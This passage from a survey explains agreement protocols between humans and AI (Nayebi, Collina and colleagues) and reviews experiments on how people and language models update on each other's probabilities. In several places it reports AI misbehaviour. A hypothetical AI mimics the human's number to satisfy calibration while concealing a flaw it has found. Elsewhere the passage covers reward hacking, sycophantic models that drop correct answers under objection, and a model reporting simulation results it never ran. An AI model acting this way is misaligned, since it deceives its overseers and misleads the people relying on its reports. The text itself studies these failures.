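3. Once such a prior exists, they all adopt it and continue with Aaronson's procedure until they are within ε of each other.

The earlier file-format example shows how talking can produce a common prior. The update is safe only if its format, which the AI knows, matches the server's, which the human knows. Suppose the human assigns a match probability 1/3 whatever the server's format, while the AI assigns it 0.7 if the update's format is old and 0.6 if it is new. No single prior fits both, because any prior that fits the human gives a match probability 1/3, and any prior that fits the AI gives it at least 0.6. But if the AI announces 0.7, the human learns that the update's format is old, compares it with the server's, and announces 1 or 0. Both are then certain of the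 true state, and any prior that gives that state positive probability could have produced their beliefs.

### How the cost grows with the number of states

Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is of the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term covers the search for a common prior. An agent can split its partition at most D − 1 times before it knows the state exactly, so N agents can make fewer than ND splits in total. Nayebi argues that agents who still disagree need only about N messages to produce the next split. The second term covers the conversation after the agents have adopted the common prior. Replacing exact numbers with "high", "medium" and "low" leaves the bound unchanged.

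Nayebi also proved lower bounds. For some objectives and priors, any procedure at all needs of the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. For a narrower class of procedures, the requirement rises to

MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)] bits,

where ν is the prior distance. Nayebi omits the ½ from Hellman's formula and usually compares the agents' actual priors, so ν is 0.8 for the human and the AI before the test.

Three conditions define the class. First, the agents must reconcile their priors through a particular set of equations from Hellman and Samet. Second, a message of b bits may change the odds between two states by a factor of at most βᵇ, for some fixed β. If β is 2, reporting a passed test takes at least two bits, because a pass multiplies the odds by 4. Third, the agents' information must link the states in exactly one way. This holds if there are three states, Alice can tell only {1, 2} from {3}, and Bob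 can tell only {1} from {2, 3}. It does not hold for a human and an AI who have seen exactly the same evidence.

To see how a large D affects the bounds, suppose one human and one AI discuss a single objective, with ε and δ both 0.1 and ν at 0.8. The number of states doubles with every yes-or-no feature of the update that matters. The table sets the unknown constants in the bounds to 1, so it shows only how the bounds grow.

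| Yes-or-no features | States | Messages to find a common prior (upper bound) | Messages after that (upper bound) | Bits needed in the narrower class (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1.28 million | 3,290 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 4.2 million | 1.28 million | 3.4 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 4.3 billion | 1.28 million | 3.4 billion |

At one message a second, the search for a common prior would take up to seven weeks with 20 features and up to 136 years with 30.

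Yet the parties could tell each other all 20 features in 20 bits. The lower bound is much larger because it concerns their priors, and a prior over a million states is a list of a million probabilities. Real priors usually have more structure. For example, if both parties treat the features as independent, each prior reduces to 20 numbers. Nayebi likewise concludes that alignment is feasible only for people who limit their objectives and use a task's structure.

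### What adopting the constructed prior means

In step 3, the agents adopt the prior that the computer has just constructed without changing their current beliefs. As in Hellman and Pintér's five-state example, the new prior reproduces every agent's current posteriors.

The guarantee is that the agents reach agreement with probability 1 − δ according to the constructed prior, which may be one that none of them ever held. An agent whose own prior gives more weight to the exceptional states could reasonably expect the conversation to fail more often. The agents also adopt the constructed prior for one task only, so a human and an AI who have settled one update this way may start from 0.5 and 0.9 again on the next.

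A more serious difficulty is that the agents may never reach step 3. Nayebi's count of messages relies on the claim that while agents disagree, one of them will soon hear something that rules out a state. This claim follows from Aumann's theorem when the agents have a common prior, but it can fail when they don't. After the public failed test, the human and the AI learn nothing from each other's announcements and no single prior fits both, so they repeat step 1 forever.

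The procedure therefore works when the agents have enough private information and their announcements reveal it. It cannot settle a disagreement that comes only from different priors. To adopt a common prior after the failed test, the human or the AI would have to give up their own, and the procedure gives neither a reason to do so. They would need another argument, such as evidence about which prior came from the more reliable process.

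### Limited computing power and rare states

People and AI systems cannot do exact Bayesian calculations over a billion states. Nayebi also studied agents that can only score a given state and draw random samples from one another's priors. Their computing time can grow exponentially with D. If the agents must also pass for perfect Bayesians, the bound on the number of scoring and sampling operations has about 19 trillion digits, even with a common prior, one task, two agents and very loose tolerances of 1/2. This is an upper bound for one procedure, so a better one might be much faster.

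Rare states are a harder obstacle, at least for procedures that rely on sampling. Suppose the human's and the AI's priors on a particular disaster differ by only one part in a million. Nayebi proved that in such cases the agents may need on the order of a million samples before they begin to talk. From this and the other lower bounds, Nayebi concludes that *reward hacking*, in which an AI scores well on its objective without doing what people wanted, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough set of states. The practical advice is to concentrate testing on the states where a mistake would be most dangerous, which helps only if people can identify those states in advance.

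Nayebi draws a similar lesson from the general lower bound, which grows with the number of objectives. If "all human values" meant a separate objective for every state, M would be as large as D, and no procedure could handle that many. But the bound describes the hardest combinations of objectives. Many human values overlap, and agreeing on a few might settle most of the rest. Nayebi recommends starting with a small set that nearly everyone can accept, such as the five ranked objectives in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*.

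These procedures assume cooperative agents who announce what they really expect and whose partitions are common knowledge, but few people could say which situations a neural network can tell apart. Nayebi concedes that neither humans nor AI systems are perfect Bayesians, and offers the procedures to prove that agreement is possible, not for practical use. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi defended the idealization by arguing that anything inefficient for ideal agents is worth avoiding in practice. This is good advice for people who need the same kind of agreement, but a different kind can be much more efficient to reach.

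### Replacing priors with a track record

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) begins with a doctor who works with a predictive model. The model has learned from many more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day brings a new case, whose outcome is a number between 0 and 1. The model makes a prediction, the doctor replies with another, and they alternate until two successive predictions are within ε of each other. Both then learn the outcome. The theory makes no assumption about where the cases come from, and even allows an adversary to choose them.

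In place of a common prior, each party must meet a condition on its record. A forecaster is calibrated in the ordinary sense if, for example, 70% of the updates it calls 70% likely to be safe turn out to be safe. *Conversation calibration* also takes into account what the other party has just said. For every round of the conversation, and for all numbers v and v′,

average outcome = v, over the cases in which the other party said v′ in the previous round and this party then said v.

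Nobody's record would fit this exactly, so Collina and colleagues allow small errors and group similar predictions together.

In the deployment example, this condition would force both parties to change their estimates. Suppose 700 of 1,000 updates are safe, and the test fails 140 of the safe ones and 240 of the 300 harmful ones. Then 37% of the updates that fail are safe. If the parties talk only after seeing the test result, the human's estimate of 0.2 and the AI's estimate of 0.692 both conflict with this rate. Each may keep any prior, but the probabilities they announce have to match how often updates turn out to be safe.

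### Why calibrated parties agree

Suppose that on 100 updates the AI says 0.9 and a conversation-calibrated human replies 0.6. Then 60 of those updates are safe. The total squared error of the AI's predictions is

60 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.9² = 33,

and that of the human's is

60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6² = 24.

The difference of 9 equals 100 × (0.9 − 0.6)². In general, a calibrated reply that differs from the previous prediction by more than ε lowers the squared error by more than ε² per case.

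Each round that leaves more than a fraction δ of all cases in dispute lowers the average squared error by more than ε²δ. Since this error lies between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the cases can still be in dispute after about 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This is Aaronson's bound. Like his proof, this one limits the number of rounds by showing that each disputed round changes a bounded quantity by a minimum amount, but it uses recorded outcomes instead of averages under a common prior.

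The parties' predictions also become more accurate on average as they talk. If at least a fraction δ of cases last k rounds, the average squared error over all cases is by then about kε²δ lower than that of either party's opening predictions. In any particular case, the conversation may still lead both parties further from the truth.

These results can require a very long record of cases. Collina and colleagues provide an algorithm that turns any predictive model into a conversation-calibrated one. It keeps the model's opening prediction and corrects the later ones, using the outcomes of earlier cases in which the other party gave a similar reply. If both parties use it, they need on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases. Ignoring the constant, that is a billion cases when ε and δ are both 0.1, and about two million when both are 0.2. The bound covers the worst sequence an adversary could choose, so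 fewer cases may be enough in practice, but a firm that releases a thousand updates a year could not rely on the guarantee.

The algorithm keeps the model calibrated whatever the human says, but quick agreement also requires the human to be calibrated. A human who answers 0.2 every time, regardless of the record, can prevent agreement forever.

### Exchanging only recommendations

Doctors rarely think in exact probabilities, so Collina and colleagues also studied a version in which the parties name only the action they would take. They agree when each thinks the other's recommendation is within ε of the best available, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1. The calibration condition is correspondingly weaker. Each party's underlying predictions must be right on average over the cases with any given pair of recommendations, such as "deploy" from the AI followed by "hold back" from the human. With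 two possible actions, there are only four pairs to check in each round.

Given a long enough record, the parties agree in all but a fraction δ of cases within about 1/(2εδ) + 1 rounds. With ε and δ at 0.1, the bound is 51 rounds, compared with 1,000 when they exchange probabilities. The bound is lower because it is based on improvement in decisions rather than predictions. A party that rejects the other's recommendation expects its own to be better by more than ε, and calibration makes this expectation correct on average. Each round therefore adds at least ε of utility per disputed case, whereas the earlier argument gave only ε² of accuracy. The number of possible outcomes affects how many cases the parties need, but not how many rounds.

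After a failed test in the deployment example, the AI expects to lose only 0.08 by accepting "hold back", but the human expects to lose 1.40 by accepting "deploy", so they have not agreed. If 37% of failed updates on record are safe, a calibrated AI would expect to lose about 0.9 by deploying one, so it would also recommend holding back.

### Whether agreement pools what the parties know

Conversation calibration applies to the numbers a party announces, not to its private beliefs. This makes the theorem robust to some kinds of insincerity, but it also lets a party meet the condition while contributing nothing. Suppose 70% of updates are safe. An AI could open with 0.7 every time, then repeat the human's reply. If the human is calibrated, so is the AI, and they agree at once. An AI that had spotted a fatal flaw in the code could follow this strategy without mentioning the flaw. Collina and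 colleagues assume that the parties act in good faith.

Even honest parties can agree without pooling their information, as in the original case of the two file formats, where both say 1/2 although together they know the answer. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that prevent this, and replaced calibration with a stronger requirement called *no conversation swap regret*. It requires that, across all the cases where the other party said v′ and this party then said v, no rule of an agreed kind that uses only this party's information would have predicted the outcomes better than v did. An AI that ignores a visible flaw and repeats the human's number fails this test if the agreed kind includes a rule that accounts for the flaw.

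They also require that if some joint rule, using both parties' information, predicts better than always guessing the average outcome, then at least one party has a rule of its own that predicts at least slightly better than that guess. Collina and colleagues call this a *weak learning* condition and prove that when it holds, the parties' final predictions are about as accurate over the whole sequence as the best joint rule, without either party having to show the other its data.

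Linear rules, which predict with a weighted sum of the facts, satisfy the condition. If a weighted sum of both parties' facts helps to predict the outcome, then at least one party's part of the sum must be correlated with the outcome. Suppose a bug in an update does damage of 0.5, an overloaded server adds 0.5, and each independently has a 50% chance of being present. The AI knows whether there is a bug, and the human knows whether the server is overloaded. The AI announces expected damage of 0.75 if there is a bug and 0.25 if there isn't, so the human can tell which is the case and work out the exact damage.

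The file format example is different because neither format alone is evidence about whether the two match. The guarantee for linear rules still holds, but it doesn't help here, since the best linear rule that uses both formats also predicts 1/2 every time. To do better, the parties would have to compare the formats directly.

### A decision without precedent

Nayebi's table of earlier frameworks lists *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, by Collina and colleagues, as another way to do without a common prior, and Nayebi describes the new framework as general enough to include it. But the two offer different guarantees. Nayebi's agents are supposed to agree about the case in front of them, provided they are ideal reasoners with enough private information to reveal. The protocols of Collina and colleagues require much less reasoning ability, but they need a long series of cases and guarantee agreement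 only in most of them. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are "necessarily about sequences of many interactions".

The series must also include the outcome of every case. When the human holds an update back, nobody finds out whether it would have been safe unless someone runs it on an isolated copy of the server. A record of only the deployed updates could not be used to check the parties' predictions about the updates that were held back.

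Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. If δ is 0.01 and there are a million updates, the parties may still disagree about 10,000 of them, and those could be the most dangerous ones. An AI could have an excellent record on a million routine updates and be badly wrong about the one that controls a power station, because a single case barely affects its calibration.

Collina and colleagues also have a version for a single conversation. They imagine two Bayesians who face an endless series of independent cases drawn from a prior that both know. Bayesians with a correct prior are conversation-calibrated, so they agree quickly in most cases. Because the cases are statistically alike, they must also be likely to agree quickly on the first, and the rest of the series doesn't have to take place. With probability at least 1 − δ, they come within ε of each other after at most 3/(ε²δ) messages.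 But this argument requires a prior that is both common and correct. A human who starts at 0.5 and an AI that starts at 0.9 cannot both have the correct prior, and if they knew which of them did, they would have little reason to disagree.

So neither approach covers a decision such as whether to give an AI control of a company's backups for the first time, if the human and the AI have the same evidence but different priors. They could treat the decision as one of a series and look at their records on similar decisions. But the AI may compare it to the thousands of routine changes it has predicted well, while the human compares it to the few times someone lost the backups. They cannot determine from the records which comparison is right, so they would still disagree, now about which cases count as similar.

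## How people respond when an AI disagrees with them

The theory so far mostly assumes that each party has a definite prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. In recent experiments, people usually shifted their views towards those of an AI that contradicted them, but often too far or not far enough. The probabilities a language model gives can also depend on how someone asks for them and in which conversation.

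When a person still disagrees with an AI after hearing its advice, the cause may be private information, a different prior, or an error in combining the two opinions. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what the person believed before and after the advice, and needs enough known outcomes to estimate how reliable the advice was.

### Learning how accurate an AI is

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI assistant, scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

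At the start of each task, participants also said how they would revise their estimate of the AI's accuracy if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who would move from 60% to 64% or 54% is revising like a Bayesian who has already seen nine answers, and that Bayesian is the person's benchmark. Participants moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as their benchmarks required. If the AI then answered three of ten grammar questions correctly, the benchmark estimate would fall from 60% to 44%, while someone who moved 0.52 times as far would still be at 52%.

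Different priors cannot explain the shortfall, because each benchmark starts from the participant's own prior. Private information probably doesn't explain it either, since everyone saw which answers were right. But noise in the answers to the hypothetical questions would pull the estimate below 1 even if participants were perfect Bayesians, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

Participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count this as an error because the tasks were unrelated. But a Bayesian who took a system's accuracy on one task as evidence of its general quality might do the same. Before participants had seen any answers, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting estimate about 8 points higher, which looks like a difference in priors.

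These beliefs predicted whether people delegated to the AI. Each 10-point rise in the AI's estimated accuracy raised the odds of letting it answer by about 21%, and each 10-point rise in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Someone who delegated half the time when they put the AI's accuracy at 50% would delegate about 68% of the time if they put it at 90%. The connection is fairly loose, since a person who only wanted the right answer would delegate whenever they thought the AI was more likely to be right than they were. Delegating these answers is also far from total trust, which concerns every decision the AI might make.

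### Responding to a single recommendation

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. An AI then recommended "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, so most would have been right more often by always following the AI.

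Half the participants learned the AI's accuracy, which was about 83% for people over 21 and 70% for people under 21. The last column below applies Bayes' rule to these rates, assuming that the AI's errors are independent of the participant's.

| Probability of "over 21" before advice | AI's recommendation | Average probability after advice | Probability by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Over 21 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
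| About 0.45 | Over 21 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| About 0.55 | Under 21 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 0.976 | Under 21 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

By this standard, people revised too little when they were unsure and too much when they were nearly certain. If the AI and the participants tended to misjudge the same faces, its advice was less informative than assumed in the table. That would justify the small revisions but make the large ones harder to justify.

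Telling participants the error rates hardly changed how they updated, but it also hardly changed how accurate they thought the AI was. Participants who had been told that the AI was right 76% of the time later put its accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among those who had been told nothing. A low opinion of the AI, rather than a failure to combine the opinions well, could therefore still explain how they updated. Kovach and colleagues point out that there is no single Bayesian answer for the participants who were told nothing, because the right revision depends on how a person thinks the AI produces its recommendations.

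People are cautious with human advice too. In the forecasting experiment from *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants moved on average 41% of the way towards a personal AI's forecast and 44% of the way towards a human expert's.

Some people move away from the AI's view. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), users who read an AI's reply switched to its opposing view in 21.0% of cases, did not change their belief in 22.1%, and moved in the opposite direction to the AI in 19.3%. Moving away can be correct, as it was for the human in the deployment example who treated the AI's 0.692 as bad news. To distinguish such inference from confusion, a researcher would have to ask users what they thought the AI believed before it saw any evidence.

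### Radiologists and overlapping evidence

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the three causes. They asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Some radiologists read the same X-ray under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

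The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and its advice moved their probability estimates 18% closer to its own. But the advice did not make them more accurate on average. It improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure.

Part of the disagreement came from private information. The AI saw only the X-ray, and giving radiologists the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Their judgments also helped predict the correct diagnosis even when the AI's prediction was known.

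The radiologists also made two kinds of error in combining the opinions. First, they gave the AI too little weight. In the model that best fits the data,

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^0.26 × (radiologist's own odds)^0.88,

where a Bayesian would use 1 for both exponents. Suppose a radiologist puts a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely if the condition is present. If the two opinions rest on independent evidence, the answer should be 69%. The formula gives 34%.

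The second error was that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, this prediction is evidence for the condition. But if the X-ray has features that would usually lead the AI to predict 50%, a prediction of 30% is evidence against the condition for a radiologist who has already seen those features. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

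The AI's advice would still have helped the radiologists if their only mistake had been giving it too little weight. But they also ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone. The researchers leave open whether the radiologists updated their beliefs incorrectly or updated correctly from a mistaken view of the AI. Only 16% of the radiologists said in a closing survey that the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

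Researchers can also study overlap by comparing two AIs. A person who allows for shared evidence will give less weight to an AI that mostly repeats what they know, while a person who ignores it will treat both AIs alike. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 2,199 answers from 315 online workers, who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The AI's help raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%, but they gave its information only 0.285 times the weight that Bayes' rule required. The workers' evidence overlapped with the AI's by only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, too little to show how well they allowed for the overlap.

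When workers and GPT-4o disagreed, the workers followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that followed it 92% of the time would have raised their accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because the workers could read Llama's reasoning and catch mistakes.

The figure of 0.285 probably overstates the workers' error. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's information by its accuracy over as many as 50 attempts at each question, but a worker saw only one conversation. A worker who did not know how reliable the AI was on a question had good reason to give its answer less weight. The model also treats low trust as a discount applied after updating, because Kong and colleagues could not tell from the data whether it was a belief about the AI's ability.

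### Whether language models have coherent probabilities

Language models can contradict themselves about probabilities from one conversation to the next. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events. These probabilities must follow certain rules. For example, a film cannot be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than to score at least 90%. If a model breaks such a rule, a bookmaker could sell it a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. When each question came in a separate conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half of the cases for nearly every combination of model and rule. When the questions came in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. Filbry and colleagues attribute the difference to the "absence of a persistent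 common representation" across conversations.

They also used invented proteins to test how well models update probabilities. Each model received a prior over eight classes of protein, a description of how six experiments worked, and the results. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' final probability for the true class was over 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run, but it came close to the exact answer once it could run code.

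These tests supplied the prior, so they show that a model can update a given prior but not that it has a stable one of its own. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) instead compared GPT-4o's and Claude's final probabilities with the ones implied by their own stated priors and likelihoods, and found a fairly good match. In one of its tests, however, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio makes the posterior 1 for any prior above zero, so we learn almost nothing about a model's prior when it passes such a test.

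Another test for drift has a model predict the next item in a series, adds the prediction to the text, and repeats. A Bayesian learns nothing from its own predictions, so its forecasts should not move in a consistent direction on average. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that models failed this test in experiments by Falck and colleagues in 2024. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a problem with long interactions as well, finding that the correlation between models' revisions and the Bayesian ones fell as its games went on.

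### Yielding to an objection

A model may also change its answer simply because the user objects. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on questions from four datasets. The user responded to a correct answer by suggesting a wrong one and asking whether the model was sure, while a model that answered incorrectly received a note with relevant evidence. Depending on the model, the objection led it to abandon 17% to 74% of its correct answers on average, and the note led it to correct 54% to 64% of its wrong ones.

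Some of this yielding could be rational, because the models had answered only about half the questions correctly and a usually reliable user's opinion should therefore carry weight. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as moving towards the user by more than the evidence justifies. To measure the excess, researchers would have to vary how often the user is right and check whether the model yields more to users who are right more often.

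Still, this explanation doesn't easily account for all of the behavior. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 91% of its correct answers after a bare objection, but corrected only 56% of its wrong ones when the user presented real evidence as their own claim. The objection was easier to follow because it named an answer, but it contained much less information than the evidence. Training the model to resist objections on this dataset reduced yielding by 33 percentage points, but also reduced corrections in response to the evidence by 54 percentage points.

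Models can also stick to their initial answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, yet gave opposing advice too much weight compared with supporting advice. Reasoning does not always prevent models from adopting a user's mistake. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), a user stated a false belief to models with reasoning switched on. Among answers that had first been uncertain, 56.1% of Qwen's and 39.8% of Doubao's changed to match the false belief.

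A model that yields in this way is not converging in Aumann's sense. Suppose the human and the AI share a prior of 0.5 that an update is safe, and the AI moves to 0.9 after reading the code. If the human objects without evidence and the AI retreats to 0.5, they agree, but the human loses the benefit of what the AI read and may conclude that it found nothing. Over a long record, about 90% of the updates in such cases would be safe, so the AI's final 0.5 would fail conversation calibration.

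An AI that tries to please can also mislead a human who updates correctly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who states a hypothesis to a chatbot and receives examples chosen to fit it. Suppose the user initially gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and believes each example is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true. Three examples raise the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985. If the chatbot would have found three such examples whether or not the hypothesis was true, the user has learned nothing about whether it is true.

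### Whether either side can know the other's prior

These results make it harder to infer evidence from a stated probability, as the human did by dividing out the AI's prior. Suppose a human in the deployment example sees a failed test but gives it only half its proper weight by using the square root of the likelihood ratio. The human's odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2 instead of 1:4, so the human reports a probability of 0.33. An AI that knows the human's prior but assumes the human updated correctly would infer a test result only half as unfavourable as the real one.

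If separate conversations produce contradictory probabilities, a single answer from a fresh copy of the AI is only a rough guide to its prior. An engineer would have to ask the same question and related ones many times, and treat the spread of answers as uncertainty about the prior. Sethi and Yildiz showed that the less a listener knows about an adviser's prior, the less the listener can learn from the adviser's opinion.

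Writing down their priors would help the human and the AI see each other's starting points. Reasoning models were mostly coherent within one conversation and could update a prior they were given. Filbry and colleagues recommend that an AI carry an explicit record of its beliefs between conversations. The human can likewise record a probability before hearing the AI's. However, a written prior is useful only if it governs what its owner later says and does.
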